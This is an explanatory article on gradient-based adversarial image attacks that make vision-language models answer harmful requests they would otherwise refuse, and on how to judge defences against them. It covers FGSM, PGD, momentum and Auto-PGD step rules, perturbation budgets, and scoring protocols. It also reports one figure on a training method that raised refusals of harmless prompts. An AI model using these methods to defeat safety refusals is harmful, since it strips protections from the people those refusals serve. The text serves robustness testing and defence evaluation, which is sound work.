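# Gradient-based image attacks on the safety refusals of vision-language models, and how to judge defences against them

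## Vision-language models, refusals and adversarial images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images, such as photographs, charts or screenshots, along with written questions and answers in text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests. In 2023 researchers showed that an attacker can get around that training by changing only the image. They adjusted its pixels in many small steps, each computed from the model's weights, until the model answered requests it would normally decline. The result is called an adversarial image, and it may look like an ordinary photograph with some grain.

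Several defences now exist, and their inventors mostly argue for them with one figure, the share of attacks that still succeed. That figure's value as evidence depends on how the testers made the attack images.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. It uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

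An image also has to enter this process as vectors. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on vision-language models, Vo (2026) describes them as a visual encoder, a language model, and a piece that connects the two. A typical encoder cuts the image into small square patches, say 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that update each one with information from the others. The connecting piece, usually a projection, converts the results into vectors of the length the language model takes as input, which are called image tokens.

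LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has about the simplest version. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write it in one line:

H = W · g(X)

Here X is the image, g is the encoder, W is a single learned matrix and H is the sequence of image tokens. LLaVA splits an image into 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains, and puts the resulting vectors, one per patch, in the same sequence as the vectors of the text prompt.

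Newer models compress images more. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches down to 256 tokens before the projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network merges each 2 by 2 block of features into one token, and the model also feeds features from the middle of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Even with these changes, the language model still receives the image as vectors that it handles like text tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in Qwen2.5-VL the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the vector that represents a token.

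### Why the path is differentiable

Once the image tokens are in the sequence, the probability of any answer depends on them. For a written prompt t and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_L:

p(y | X, t) = p(y₁ | X, t) · p(y₂ | X, t, y₁) · … · p(y_L | X, t, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Every operation between the pixels and these probabilities is a multiplication, an average or some other function with a derivative (almost everywhere, which is enough in practice). By the chain rule, the whole path has a derivative too, so for each pixel value one can compute how much the probability of a chosen answer would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Together, these numbers are the gradient with respect to the image.

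Developers depend on the same calculation to train these models. After a first stage that changes only the connector, the Qwen Team trains Qwen3-VL's image encoder, connector and language model together, which requires passing derivatives from the answer back to the encoder. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels.

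NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an image attack with a harmless example. PaliGemma 2, a small open model, receives a picture of a red traffic light and a question about whether to stop or go. The model's last layer gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. After 4 steps of pixel adjustment, "stop" still led "go" by 13.1 to 11.8, which made it nearly four times as likely. After 20 steps, "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6, which made it more than three thousand times as likely as "stop". NVIDIA then used the same method to produce the answer "eject", which no designer of a traffic system would have planned for. An attacker can aim for any token in a language model's vocabulary, whereas an image classifier has only a short list of labels to confuse.

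### What refusal training does

Refusal is the trained behaviour of declining a harmful request. Developers usually add it late in training, by fine-tuning the model on harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making such pairs about 5% of the fine-tuning data was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they want.

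Safety training raises the probability that a model produces words of refusal after a harmful prompt, using the same weights that produce all its other answers. Any input, including an image, that lowers this probability far enough leads to a different answer.

The reliability of refusals varies widely even without images. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three text-only models to refuse by three different methods and tested them on prompts that disguised harmful requests. With Gemma-2-9B, 44.2% of these attacks succeeded after plain fine-tuning on refusals. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers reduced this to 3.4%, but the model then refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that only looked suspicious, compared with 0.4% for the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, 21.8% of the attacks succeeded after training by the same method. Nguyen and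 colleagues warn against assuming that any current training method solves the problem.

Developers also no longer train only for refusal. OpenAI, for example, moved GPT-5 away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so the model can give a general answer and leave out the dangerous detail. A person or an automated grader has to read these answers, because a test that only looks for phrases such as "I can't help" would count many of the safe ones as successful attacks.

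Some early open models were built by adding an image encoder to a finished text model. In MiniGPT-4, for instance, the text model is Vicuna, and its weights stay frozen. Anything Vicuna had learned about refusing came from text, but an image token can be a vector that no word in the vocabulary produces. This may partly explain why adversarial images worked so well on such models.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

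Gradients are harder to use on a written prompt than on an image. A gradient gives a direction in the space of word vectors, but a small step in that direction almost never lands on the vector of an actual word, and the nearest word may have quite a different effect. The attacker therefore has to try many substitutions and see which help. A colour value in an image has 256 levels, which are close enough together that the attacker can compute with fractions and round at the end, with an error of at most half a level. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) refer to "(near) continuous-domain pixels" in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

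An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compare the two for MiniGPT-4, where an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, against 10^128 texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000. A blind search through so many images would be hopeless, but the extra choice helps an attacker who can use the gradient, which gives a useful direction for changing all 150,528 colour values at once.

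Qi and colleagues also compared text and image attacks. Their text attack used about 12 times as much computation as their image attack and still did worse at the same objective, even when they kept the image close to the original. They cautioned that no theorem guarantees this gap and that better text methods might narrow it.

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested a text-only attack and an image attack on Qwen2-VL without any defence, using the same 55 harmful instructions. The text-only attack succeeded on 81.82% of them. The image attack succeeded on 74.55%, using images perturbed with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change to the image within a set limit. Optimising pixels makes it easier to search for an attack, but that is no reason to think the model is safe from text attacks.

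### The perturbation budget

The limit on the image is the perturbation budget, written ε: the most that any pixel value may change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then for every colour value j

|x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε

A colour image stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255, which is why ε is written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 16/255, each value can move up or down by as many as 16 levels, about 6% of the full range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255, the maximum.

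A budget of 16/255 leaves at least 17 permitted levels for every colour value, which gives more than 10^185,000 candidates for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Other common budgets are 32/255, 64/255 (about a quarter of the range) and "unconstrained", which means no limit.

Small perturbation budgets come from research on image classifiers, where the attacker wants the picture to look unchanged. Someone who uploads an image to their own chat session does not need to hide the changes, so a small budget is a convention of the test that a real attacker need not follow. A larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with it, but real attackers sometimes do. In one category of harmful instruction, Qi and colleagues measured 87.3% success at 32/255 and 81.3% at 64/255. The drop must come from an imperfect search or from chance in the sampled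 answers.

### Attackers, judges and rates

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access, as does a developer testing their own model, but an ordinary customer of a closed service does not.

A tester can evaluate a defence with a fixed or an adaptive attack. In a fixed attack, the tester makes adversarial images against the undefended model and then shows them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows the defence and optimises the images against the defended model itself. Both attacks can be white-box and use the same budget and prompts, so they are easy to confuse in a results table.

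The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts whose answers a judge (a classifier or another language model) marks as harmful. The residual attack success is the same rate measured with a defence in place. Both rates need a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests even when the attached image is an ordinary one. When Wang and colleagues tested models with an ordinary photograph and no defence, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 24.55% of the harmful instructions and Qwen2-VL to none.

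Some image attacks don't use gradients. Wang and colleagues distinguish perturbed images from "structured" ones, which show the harmful request in plain view, as readable text or as a scene from an image generator. An attacker can make structured images without the model's weights, and a pixel budget doesn't apply to them. On undefended Qwen2-VL, images that combined a generated scene with written text succeeded in 61.25% of cases. A defence aimed at faint pixel patterns may have no effect on structured images, so a test report should give results for the two kinds separately.

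### From misread photographs to aligned models

Pixel attacks are older than vision-language models. In 2014, as NVIDIA recounts, the paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that changes invisible to people could control the output of an image classifier. Its best-known figure shows a row of very different pictures, each slightly altered, that the network labels as ostriches. Over the next decade, researchers developed stronger attacks and mostly disappointing defences.

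In 2023, two groups used gradient-based image attacks against models with refusal training. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make MiniGPT-4 follow many kinds of harmful instruction, including kinds not used to make the image. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate on requests for violent or criminal content rose from 50.1% to 80.0%. With no practical limit on the budget, Carlini and colleagues reported 100% success in making the open models they tested produce toxic words.

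These numbers describe small research models from 2023, and the starting point of 50.1% shows how little some of them refused even before the attack. The weakness persisted in the later Qwen2-VL, which refused every harmful instruction paired with an ordinary photograph but gave harmful answers to 67.27% of them when the images were perturbed at 16/255.

Another result from Carlini and colleagues has held up better than the headline figure. To test whether failed text attacks show that a model is robust, they built test cases for which they had already found a working input by brute force. The better of two leading text attacks solved 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when given ten times as much text to work with. A tester relying only on this attack would have wrongly called the model safe in most cases.

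The same doubt applies to defences against adversarial images. Wang and colleagues propose a defence based on activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors at run time to push its output away from a chosen direction. On Qwen2-VL, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the defence cut the success rate of fixed images from 67.27% to 6.06%. When they made new images against the defended model, the rate was 58.16%. A paper could report either figure as residual attack success, so a low figure alone does not show that the model is robust.

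## How the attack works: gradient steps with momentum

An attacker finds an adversarial image by searching for it, so the attack's measured success rate depends on how good the search was. The common search methods differ mainly in step size and in how much they use earlier gradients.

### The objective

Suppose a tester has N harmful prompts, t₁ to t_N, and for each one an example yᵢ of the kind of answer the model should not give. The attack looks for a single image x′ that makes such answers more likely on average:

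maximise J(x′) = (1/N) · [log p(y₁ | x′, t₁) + … + log p(y_N | x′, t_N)]

with every colour value of x′ within ε of the original and between 0 and 255

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute with. J is never positive, and it would equal 0 only if the model gave exactly these answers with probability 1. Papers usually report the loss, which is −J, so a low loss means a high J. When N = 1, the attack optimizes the image for one prompt.

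These methods come from research on image classifiers, where the attacker usually raises the loss of the correct label and accepts any wrong one. Against a vision-language model, the attacker lowers the loss of the unwanted answers, so the formulas differ only by a minus sign. Here the gradient ∇J points towards higher J, and so towards the unwanted answers.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts attack and defence into one formula. The attacker maximises the loss over all permitted changes to the image, and the developer chooses weights that make this maximum as small as possible. A claim of robustness is therefore a claim about the maximum, but a search may find only a lower value. One working image proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search might have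 succeeded.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

The gradient has one entry for every colour value. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. FGSM therefore moves nearly every colour value up or down by the whole budget.

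It may seem wasteful to throw away the sizes of the entries. For a small change η, however, J behaves almost like a linear function:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_nη_n

where g₁ to g_n are the entries of the gradient. The budget limits each colour value separately, so holding one back leaves nothing extra for the others. The best choice is to push each of them to its limit in the direction of its own gradient entry. Take two pixels with gradient (0.8, 0.2) and a budget of 2. Moving both by 2 raises J by 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. A change proportional to the gradient, (2, 0.5), raises it by only 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7.

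This also explains why small changes can have a large effect. If the gradient entries have an average size of m, the step raises J by about ε·m·n, which grows with the number of colour values n while the limit on each one stays the same. Random changes of plus or minus ε mostly cancel out and typically shift J by about ε·m·√n. For the image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, the FGSM step has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. A model's ability to cope with random noise is therefore very little evidence that it can cope with an attack.

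Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions in which a network is exactly linear and found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM is still useful, but its one long step relies on a gradient that may be accurate only near the original image.

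### Many steps: projected gradient descent

One remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) did this with a step size α smaller than ε, and clipped the pixel values after every step to keep them within the budget. Dong, Liao and colleagues later tested this on the image classifier Inception v3. With a budget of 16/255, a single step fooled the classifier on 72.3% of images, and ten short steps fooled it on all of them.

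Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues use, has the same update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)) )

Here k counts the steps and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted one. With a limit on each colour value, that is simple clipping. If the original value is v and the step proposes v′, the projection gives

min(255, v + ε, max(0, v − ε, v′))

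With ε = 16 and an original value of 250, a proposed 262 becomes 255 and a proposed 230 becomes 234. (The "descent" in the name is a convention for minimising a loss. In terms of J, the method climbs.)

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and testers often run it several times from different points. J has many local maxima, which are points where no small change raises J even though a better image may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images. The runs ended at maxima far apart, but the final losses were close together and had no extreme outliers.

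From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated better ones could exist. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, which is very different from a language model answering a question, so the same may not hold for every defended model. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a more sophisticated update rule makes a big difference on its own.

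### Adding momentum: MI-FGSM

PGD forgets each gradient as soon as it has used it. If an entry of the gradient switches between positive and negative, the pixel moves back and forth. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients and called the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM):

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

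xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁) )

The running sum g starts at zero. The attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm, ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that these values add up to 1. PGD doesn't need this step because it uses only the gradient's sign, which doesn't depend on the gradient's size. In a running sum, though, one very large gradient could outweigh all the later ones. Dong and colleagues added the normalisation because they saw the scale of the gradients vary between steps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the sum therefore accumulates the gradients' directions instead of their raw values.

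The decay factor μ sets how much weight old gradients keep. A gradient from three steps ago has weight μ³. With μ = 0, this is the ordinary iterative method. With μ = 0.5, the weights fall off as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and with μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, left and right, and we record each pixel's change from its original value. The step size is 1, the budget is 2 and the decay factor is 1. The normalised gradients at three successive steps are (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1) and (0.7, −0.3). Normalisation makes the absolute values in each pair add up to 1.

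| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum | Change with momentum | Change without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.7, 0.1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.3) | (2.4, −0.2) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

The left pixel has a positive gradient at every step, so momentum makes no difference to it. It goes to 1 and then 2. The third step would take it to 3, but the projection puts it back at 2.

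For the right pixel, the gradient becomes negative at the second step. Without momentum, the pixel reverses immediately and goes 1, 0, −1. With momentum, the running sum is still positive at 0.1, so the pixel moves up once more before reversing and goes 1, 2, 1.

A smaller decay factor gives a result in between. With μ = 0.5, the running sum for the right pixel is 0.2 at the first step, 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.1 = 0 at the second, and −0.3 at the third. The pixel moves up, stays where it is, then moves down, ending at 0.

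Without normalisation, one large early gradient can determine a pixel's final value. Suppose the first gradient were ten times as large, (8, 2), and the attack used it without normalising it. The running sum for the right pixel would be 2.0, 1.9 and 1.6. Because the sum would never turn negative, the pixel would end at its upper limit of 2.

The table holds the gradients fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real attack, the two runs would have different images after the second step, (2, 2) and (2, 0), so their gradients would differ from then on.

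The delay helps if the two negative values were a local irregularity, because momentum kept the pixel from changing in response to them. If J really is higher with a darker right pixel, the delay wasted a step.

### What momentum was for

Dong and colleagues wanted adversarial images that transfer, meaning that they also fool classifiers whose weights the attacker does not have. Images from the iterated method were known to transfer worse than those made with a single step, even though they fooled the source model (the one whose gradients the method used) almost every time.

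Their explanation is that different classifiers have similar but not identical boundaries between classes. Repeated greedy steps can lead into a small pocket that exists only in the source model. The image then overfits that model and is less likely to fool others. Steadier steps should be more likely to avoid such pockets.

For the test, they took 1,000 photographs that every classifier in the study labelled correctly, and made adversarial versions with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. These are the success rates, in per cent, of the images they made on Inception v3:

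| Classifier tested | FGSM (one step) | Iterated, no momentum | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (source) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained to resist attacks | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate of the iterated method, and the team won both attack competitions at the NIPS conference in 2017. Momentum made no difference to the success rate on the source model. When the team used three other classifiers as the source, the two methods' success rates on the source were never more than 0.1 percentage points apart.

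The reason momentum helped is less clear. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive steps and found that the direction was steadier with momentum. They also offered a second explanation, that steadier directions make the total change to the image larger under the same limit per pixel, and a larger change may transfer better. Their step size was ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel could reach its limit only if all its steps went the same way. With ten steps, a single step in the wrong direction leaves it at 80% of the limit. Old tests that used this step size may therefore have left much of the stated budget unused.

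### Momentum does not cure overfitting

Dong and colleagues tried up to ten steps and found that transfer with MI-FGSM stayed high. Tao, Dai and colleagues ran the attacks for longer in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (CVPR 2026), making images on the classifier ResNet-50 and testing them on Inception v3. Without momentum, the success rate fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. MI-FGSM's success rate was steadier but also fell with more steps. The paper's supplement compares the loss on the source model with the loss on another classifier and concludes that both methods overfit.

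Tao and colleagues blame part of the problem on the sign function. One can rewrite a signed step as an ordinary gradient step:

α · sign(g) = (α / |g|) · g

Near a maximum the gradient g shrinks, and an ordinary gradient step shrinks with it. A signed step multiplies g by α/|g|, which grows as g shrinks, so the pixel still moves by α. Suppose J is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.4, and the step size is 1. Starting from 0, the change alternates between 0 and 1 without getting any closer to 0.4. MI-FGSM has the same problem because it takes the sign of the running sum instead of the gradient. The running sum steadies the direction of the steps but doesn't affect their length.

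### Steps that adjust themselves: Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD reduces its step size as it runs, and the tester chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) to test defences, after seeing many published claims of robustness fail because the attacks used to test them had been badly tuned.

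The update has a small momentum term:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇J(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here z is the image that plain PGD would produce, and η is the current step size. The method moves three quarters of the way towards z and adds a quarter of its previous movement. MI-FGSM uses a different kind of momentum, which keeps a sum of past gradients.

The step size starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At certain checkpoints, the method halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best objective value has not improved since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

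The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps. In a run of 100, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The method thus explores widely at first and refines later. It returns the best image it found, which may not be the last one.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes each) on 43 classifiers built to resist attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so lower means a stronger attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 classifiers. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% against 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best.

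The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that the tester cannot pick a bad step size. It did worse than plain PGD mostly on classifiers with masked gradients, where the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker although harmful images still exist. Plain PGD did better in those cases with a very large step of 2ε, and Croce and Hein suggest that it was working more like a random search.

### Momentum when the attacker has the weights

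The same comparison shows that momentum matters little in a white-box attack. At the middle step size, ε/4, adding it changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points on 39 of the 43 classifiers. On the other four, momentum made the attack stronger, but by no more than 1.2 points.

The step size had a much bigger effect. Without momentum, increasing it from ε/4 to 2ε lowered robust accuracy by more than 9 points on one classifier and raised it by 11 on another. On the first classifier, plain PGD at 2ε reduced robust accuracy to 57.31%, while the version with momentum reduced it only to 61.15%.

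There is some evidence from vision-language models too. The supplement to *The Power of Decaying Steps* describes white-box attacks on the image encoders of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, which were tested on questions about text in pictures. PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 25.2 points, and MI-FGSM lowered it by 26.4. In the three other comparisons, the methods were within 0.3 points of each other, and PGD was ahead in one. These results show no large advantage for momentum, but they measure wrong answers to harmless questions, so they don't establish what would happen with refusals.

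This is roughly what one would expect, because momentum was meant to stop the image from fitting the source model too closely. In a white-box attack the source model is also the target, so a close fit does the attacker no harm. Momentum can also help an attack escape a poor local maximum, but this gains little if most maxima are about equally good, as Mądry and colleagues found. It also delays the response when the best direction really has changed, as happened with the right pixel in the example.

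Momentum may still help when the gradient is noisy. A tester who makes one image for hundreds of prompts will often compute each gradient from a small random batch of them, and a running sum evens out the differences between batches. Results on classifiers are weak evidence about this case, because each of their images has only one correct label. It makes sense to try the attack with and without momentum on the actual target and keep whichever version does better. Using MI-FGSM does not by itself make a paper's white-box test stronger.

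Images from a fixed attack can overfit the undefended model and so fail on the defended one, even when other images would succeed.

### Why a low loss is not the same as success

All of these methods are designed to raise J, but the tester wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers. The methods use J as a proxy because it has a gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack success rate depends on the text the model generates and on a judge's verdict about that text, and neither has a useful gradient with respect to the pixels.

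A classifier can withstand an attack that uses one loss and still be vulnerable to the same attack with another. Croce and Hein tested a defended classifier that labelled 81.30% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.67% against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but fell to 41.16% when Auto-PGD used a different loss. The classifier was so confident in its labels that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero almost everywhere, so the attack had no direction to follow. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

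This can happen in more ways with language models. J measures the probability of particular answers, but the model may comply in different words, or produce a few of the expected words and then refuse. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (Hao, Hooi and colleagues, 2024) found that the images with the lowest loss sometimes fail, while some with a moderately higher loss succeed.

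Part of the reason may lie in how J treats the tokens of an answer. It scores each token on the assumption that the model has already produced all the earlier ones. Consider an answer of 20 tokens under two images:

- With image A, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 19 has 0.9. The loss is 4.61 + 19 · 0.105 ≈ 6.6.
- With image B, every token has a probability of 0.7. The loss is 20 · 0.357 ≈ 7.1.

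Image A has the lower loss, but with it the model starts the unwanted answer in only 1% of attempts and presumably refuses in most of the others. With image B, the model starts that answer in 70% of attempts. It probably won't reproduce all 20 tokens exactly, but a judge doesn't require an exact match.

Averaging the loss over prompts can be similarly misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attack succeeds on a prompt whenever the loss is below 2. An image with losses of 1 and 9 on two prompts has an average loss of 5 and succeeds on one of them. An image with losses of 3 on both has a lower average but succeeds on neither.

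An image can also overfit its prompts. Even when the attack uses the target's own weights, an image optimized on 50 prompts may exploit features of those prompts, and the loss on them will keep falling after the image has stopped improving on new ones. Saving the image rounds its pixel values, so the tester should judge answers to the saved file, loaded as the model normally loads images.

### When to stop

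A flat loss curve is a poor reason to end a test. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached, at nearly every step size they tried. They also warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps. Extra steps add nothing if they keep bouncing around the same point.

Watching the success rate is better than watching the loss. The tester can save the image at regular intervals, have the model answer a set of development prompts with each saved image, and have the judge score the answers. This takes more compute than reading the loss because the model has to write full answers, so checking every step is rarely practical. The run can end once the success rate has stopped rising over several checks. The tester should then repeat the search from a few other random starts, and with a different step size or objective if the rate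 is still low.

The tester should retest the image that does best on the development prompts on new prompts before reporting its success rate. Suppose 20 saved images each have a true success rate of 20%, and the tester tries each on 50 prompts. If the results were independent, the best image would score about 30% by luck. Images from the same run resemble one another, so the real effect would be smaller, but it always raises the reported rate. Keeping only the image with the lowest loss tends to lower the rate.

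Auto-PGD's schedule depends on the planned length of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes at step 220, so an attack stopped at step 100 is still taking its largest steps and has not started refining the image. To find out whether more computation would help, the tester has to run complete attacks of, say, 100, 200 and 400 steps and compare them. Auto-PGD also returns the image with the highest J, so the tester has to save other candidates separately.

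The same stopping rule should apply with and without the defence, but a loss threshold from the undefended model should not carry over, because a defence can change the loss at which the model starts to comply. Stopping at the old threshold may end the attack on the defended model too early, and the low success rate would then reflect the threshold more than the defence.

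## Setting up the test: toxicity prompts, jailbreak prompts and scoring

To measure the success rate of a set of adversarial images, a tester has to choose prompts, pair them with images, and choose a judge for the answers. Several recent papers on defences follow a test that Wang and colleagues designed for ASTRA, their activation-steering defence. The test has two set-ups, each with its own prompts, images and score. In the toxicity set-up the model continues a piece of text, and in the jailbreak set-up it receives harmful instructions.

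### The ASTRA protocol

Wang and colleagues used PGD to turn 55 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into adversarial images, 25 for validation (tuning the defence before the test) and 30 for the test itself. They ran 2,500 steps per image, at budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 and with no limit, against three open models: MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They used another 16 adversarial images to build the defence.

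They optimised the jailbreak images on 831 harmful instructions, each paired with an affirmative reply. About half came from AdvBench, a 2023 list of harmful requests, and the rest from Anthropic's red-team data, a 2022 record of people trying to get harmful answers out of language models. They tested the images on 110 other prompts from the same two sources. Anthropic's data is called "Anthropic-HHH" in some papers and "Anthropic_Harmful" in others.

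For the toxicity test, they optimised the images on the 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues used. That earlier attack makes the sentences more probable when the model is given the image without a text prompt, and relies on the effect spreading to other language. The test prompts are 100 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of text from the web, and the model has to continue each one. Some are already offensive.

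In both set-ups, each prompt gets one randomly chosen adversarial image. A test at one budget therefore produces 110 jailbreak answers and 100 toxicity answers, and each image is used for only three or four of them on average.

### What the two scores measure

The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, a text classifier that rates a passage from 0 to 1 on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Wang and colleagues use only the first and average it over all the answers. The jailbreak score comes from a classifier that belongs to HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. It gives a yes or no verdict on each answer. For M answers:

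toxicity score = 100 · (s₁ + … + s_M) / M, where each s is between 0 and 1

attack success rate = 100 · (h₁ + … + h_M) / M, where each h is 0 or 1

Papers print both the toxicity score and the success rate with a per cent sign, but only the success rate is a share of answers. The toxicity score is the average Detoxify score multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the answers were toxic. For example, four continuations with Detoxify scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 have a toxicity score of 50, although only one of them is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 also give 50, with two above 0.5.

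The classifiers also measure different things. Detoxify rates the wording, so a polite, well-organised guide to committing a crime may score close to 0. A classifier trained on rude language may well also give a high score to an answer that most readers would find harmless. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the undefended model continues a sentence containing an insult by repeating the insult and then criticising people who use it.

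The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions on the same test. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025), raising the budget from 32/255 to 64/255 on one model lowered the Detoxify score from 14.6 to 4.8, but raised the attack success rate, as measured by the classifier Llama Guard 3, from 57.9% to 81.4%. A tester using only Detoxify would have concluded that the larger budget weakened the attack.

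The toxicity score and the jailbreak success rate can also rank models differently. With ordinary photographs, LLaVA-1.5 has the worst toxicity score of the three models Wang and colleagues tested (75.00) and MiniGPT-4 has the best (30.65). On the jailbreak prompts, MiniGPT-4 is the worst, with a success rate of 24.55%. Qwen2-VL has a toxicity score of 38.52 and a success rate of 0.00%. Averaging these two figures gives 19.26, which measures neither how offensive the model's language is nor how often it complies.

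### How later papers label the toxicity column

Two later papers on steering defences report toxicity and attack success rate (ASR) separately. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same column headings as Wang and colleagues, "Toxicity Score (%)" and "ASR (%)". *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "Toxicity Scores (%)" and "Jailbreak ASR (%)".

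Papers on attacks use the terms "attack success rate" and "toxicity rate" loosely. *STARE* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of outputs with a Detoxify score above 0.5. *JaiLIP* (2025) uses "toxicity rate" for the share of answers labelled as jailbroken, which most other papers would call an attack success rate. Column headings are therefore unreliable, and readers need to check the definitions in the metrics sections before comparing figures.

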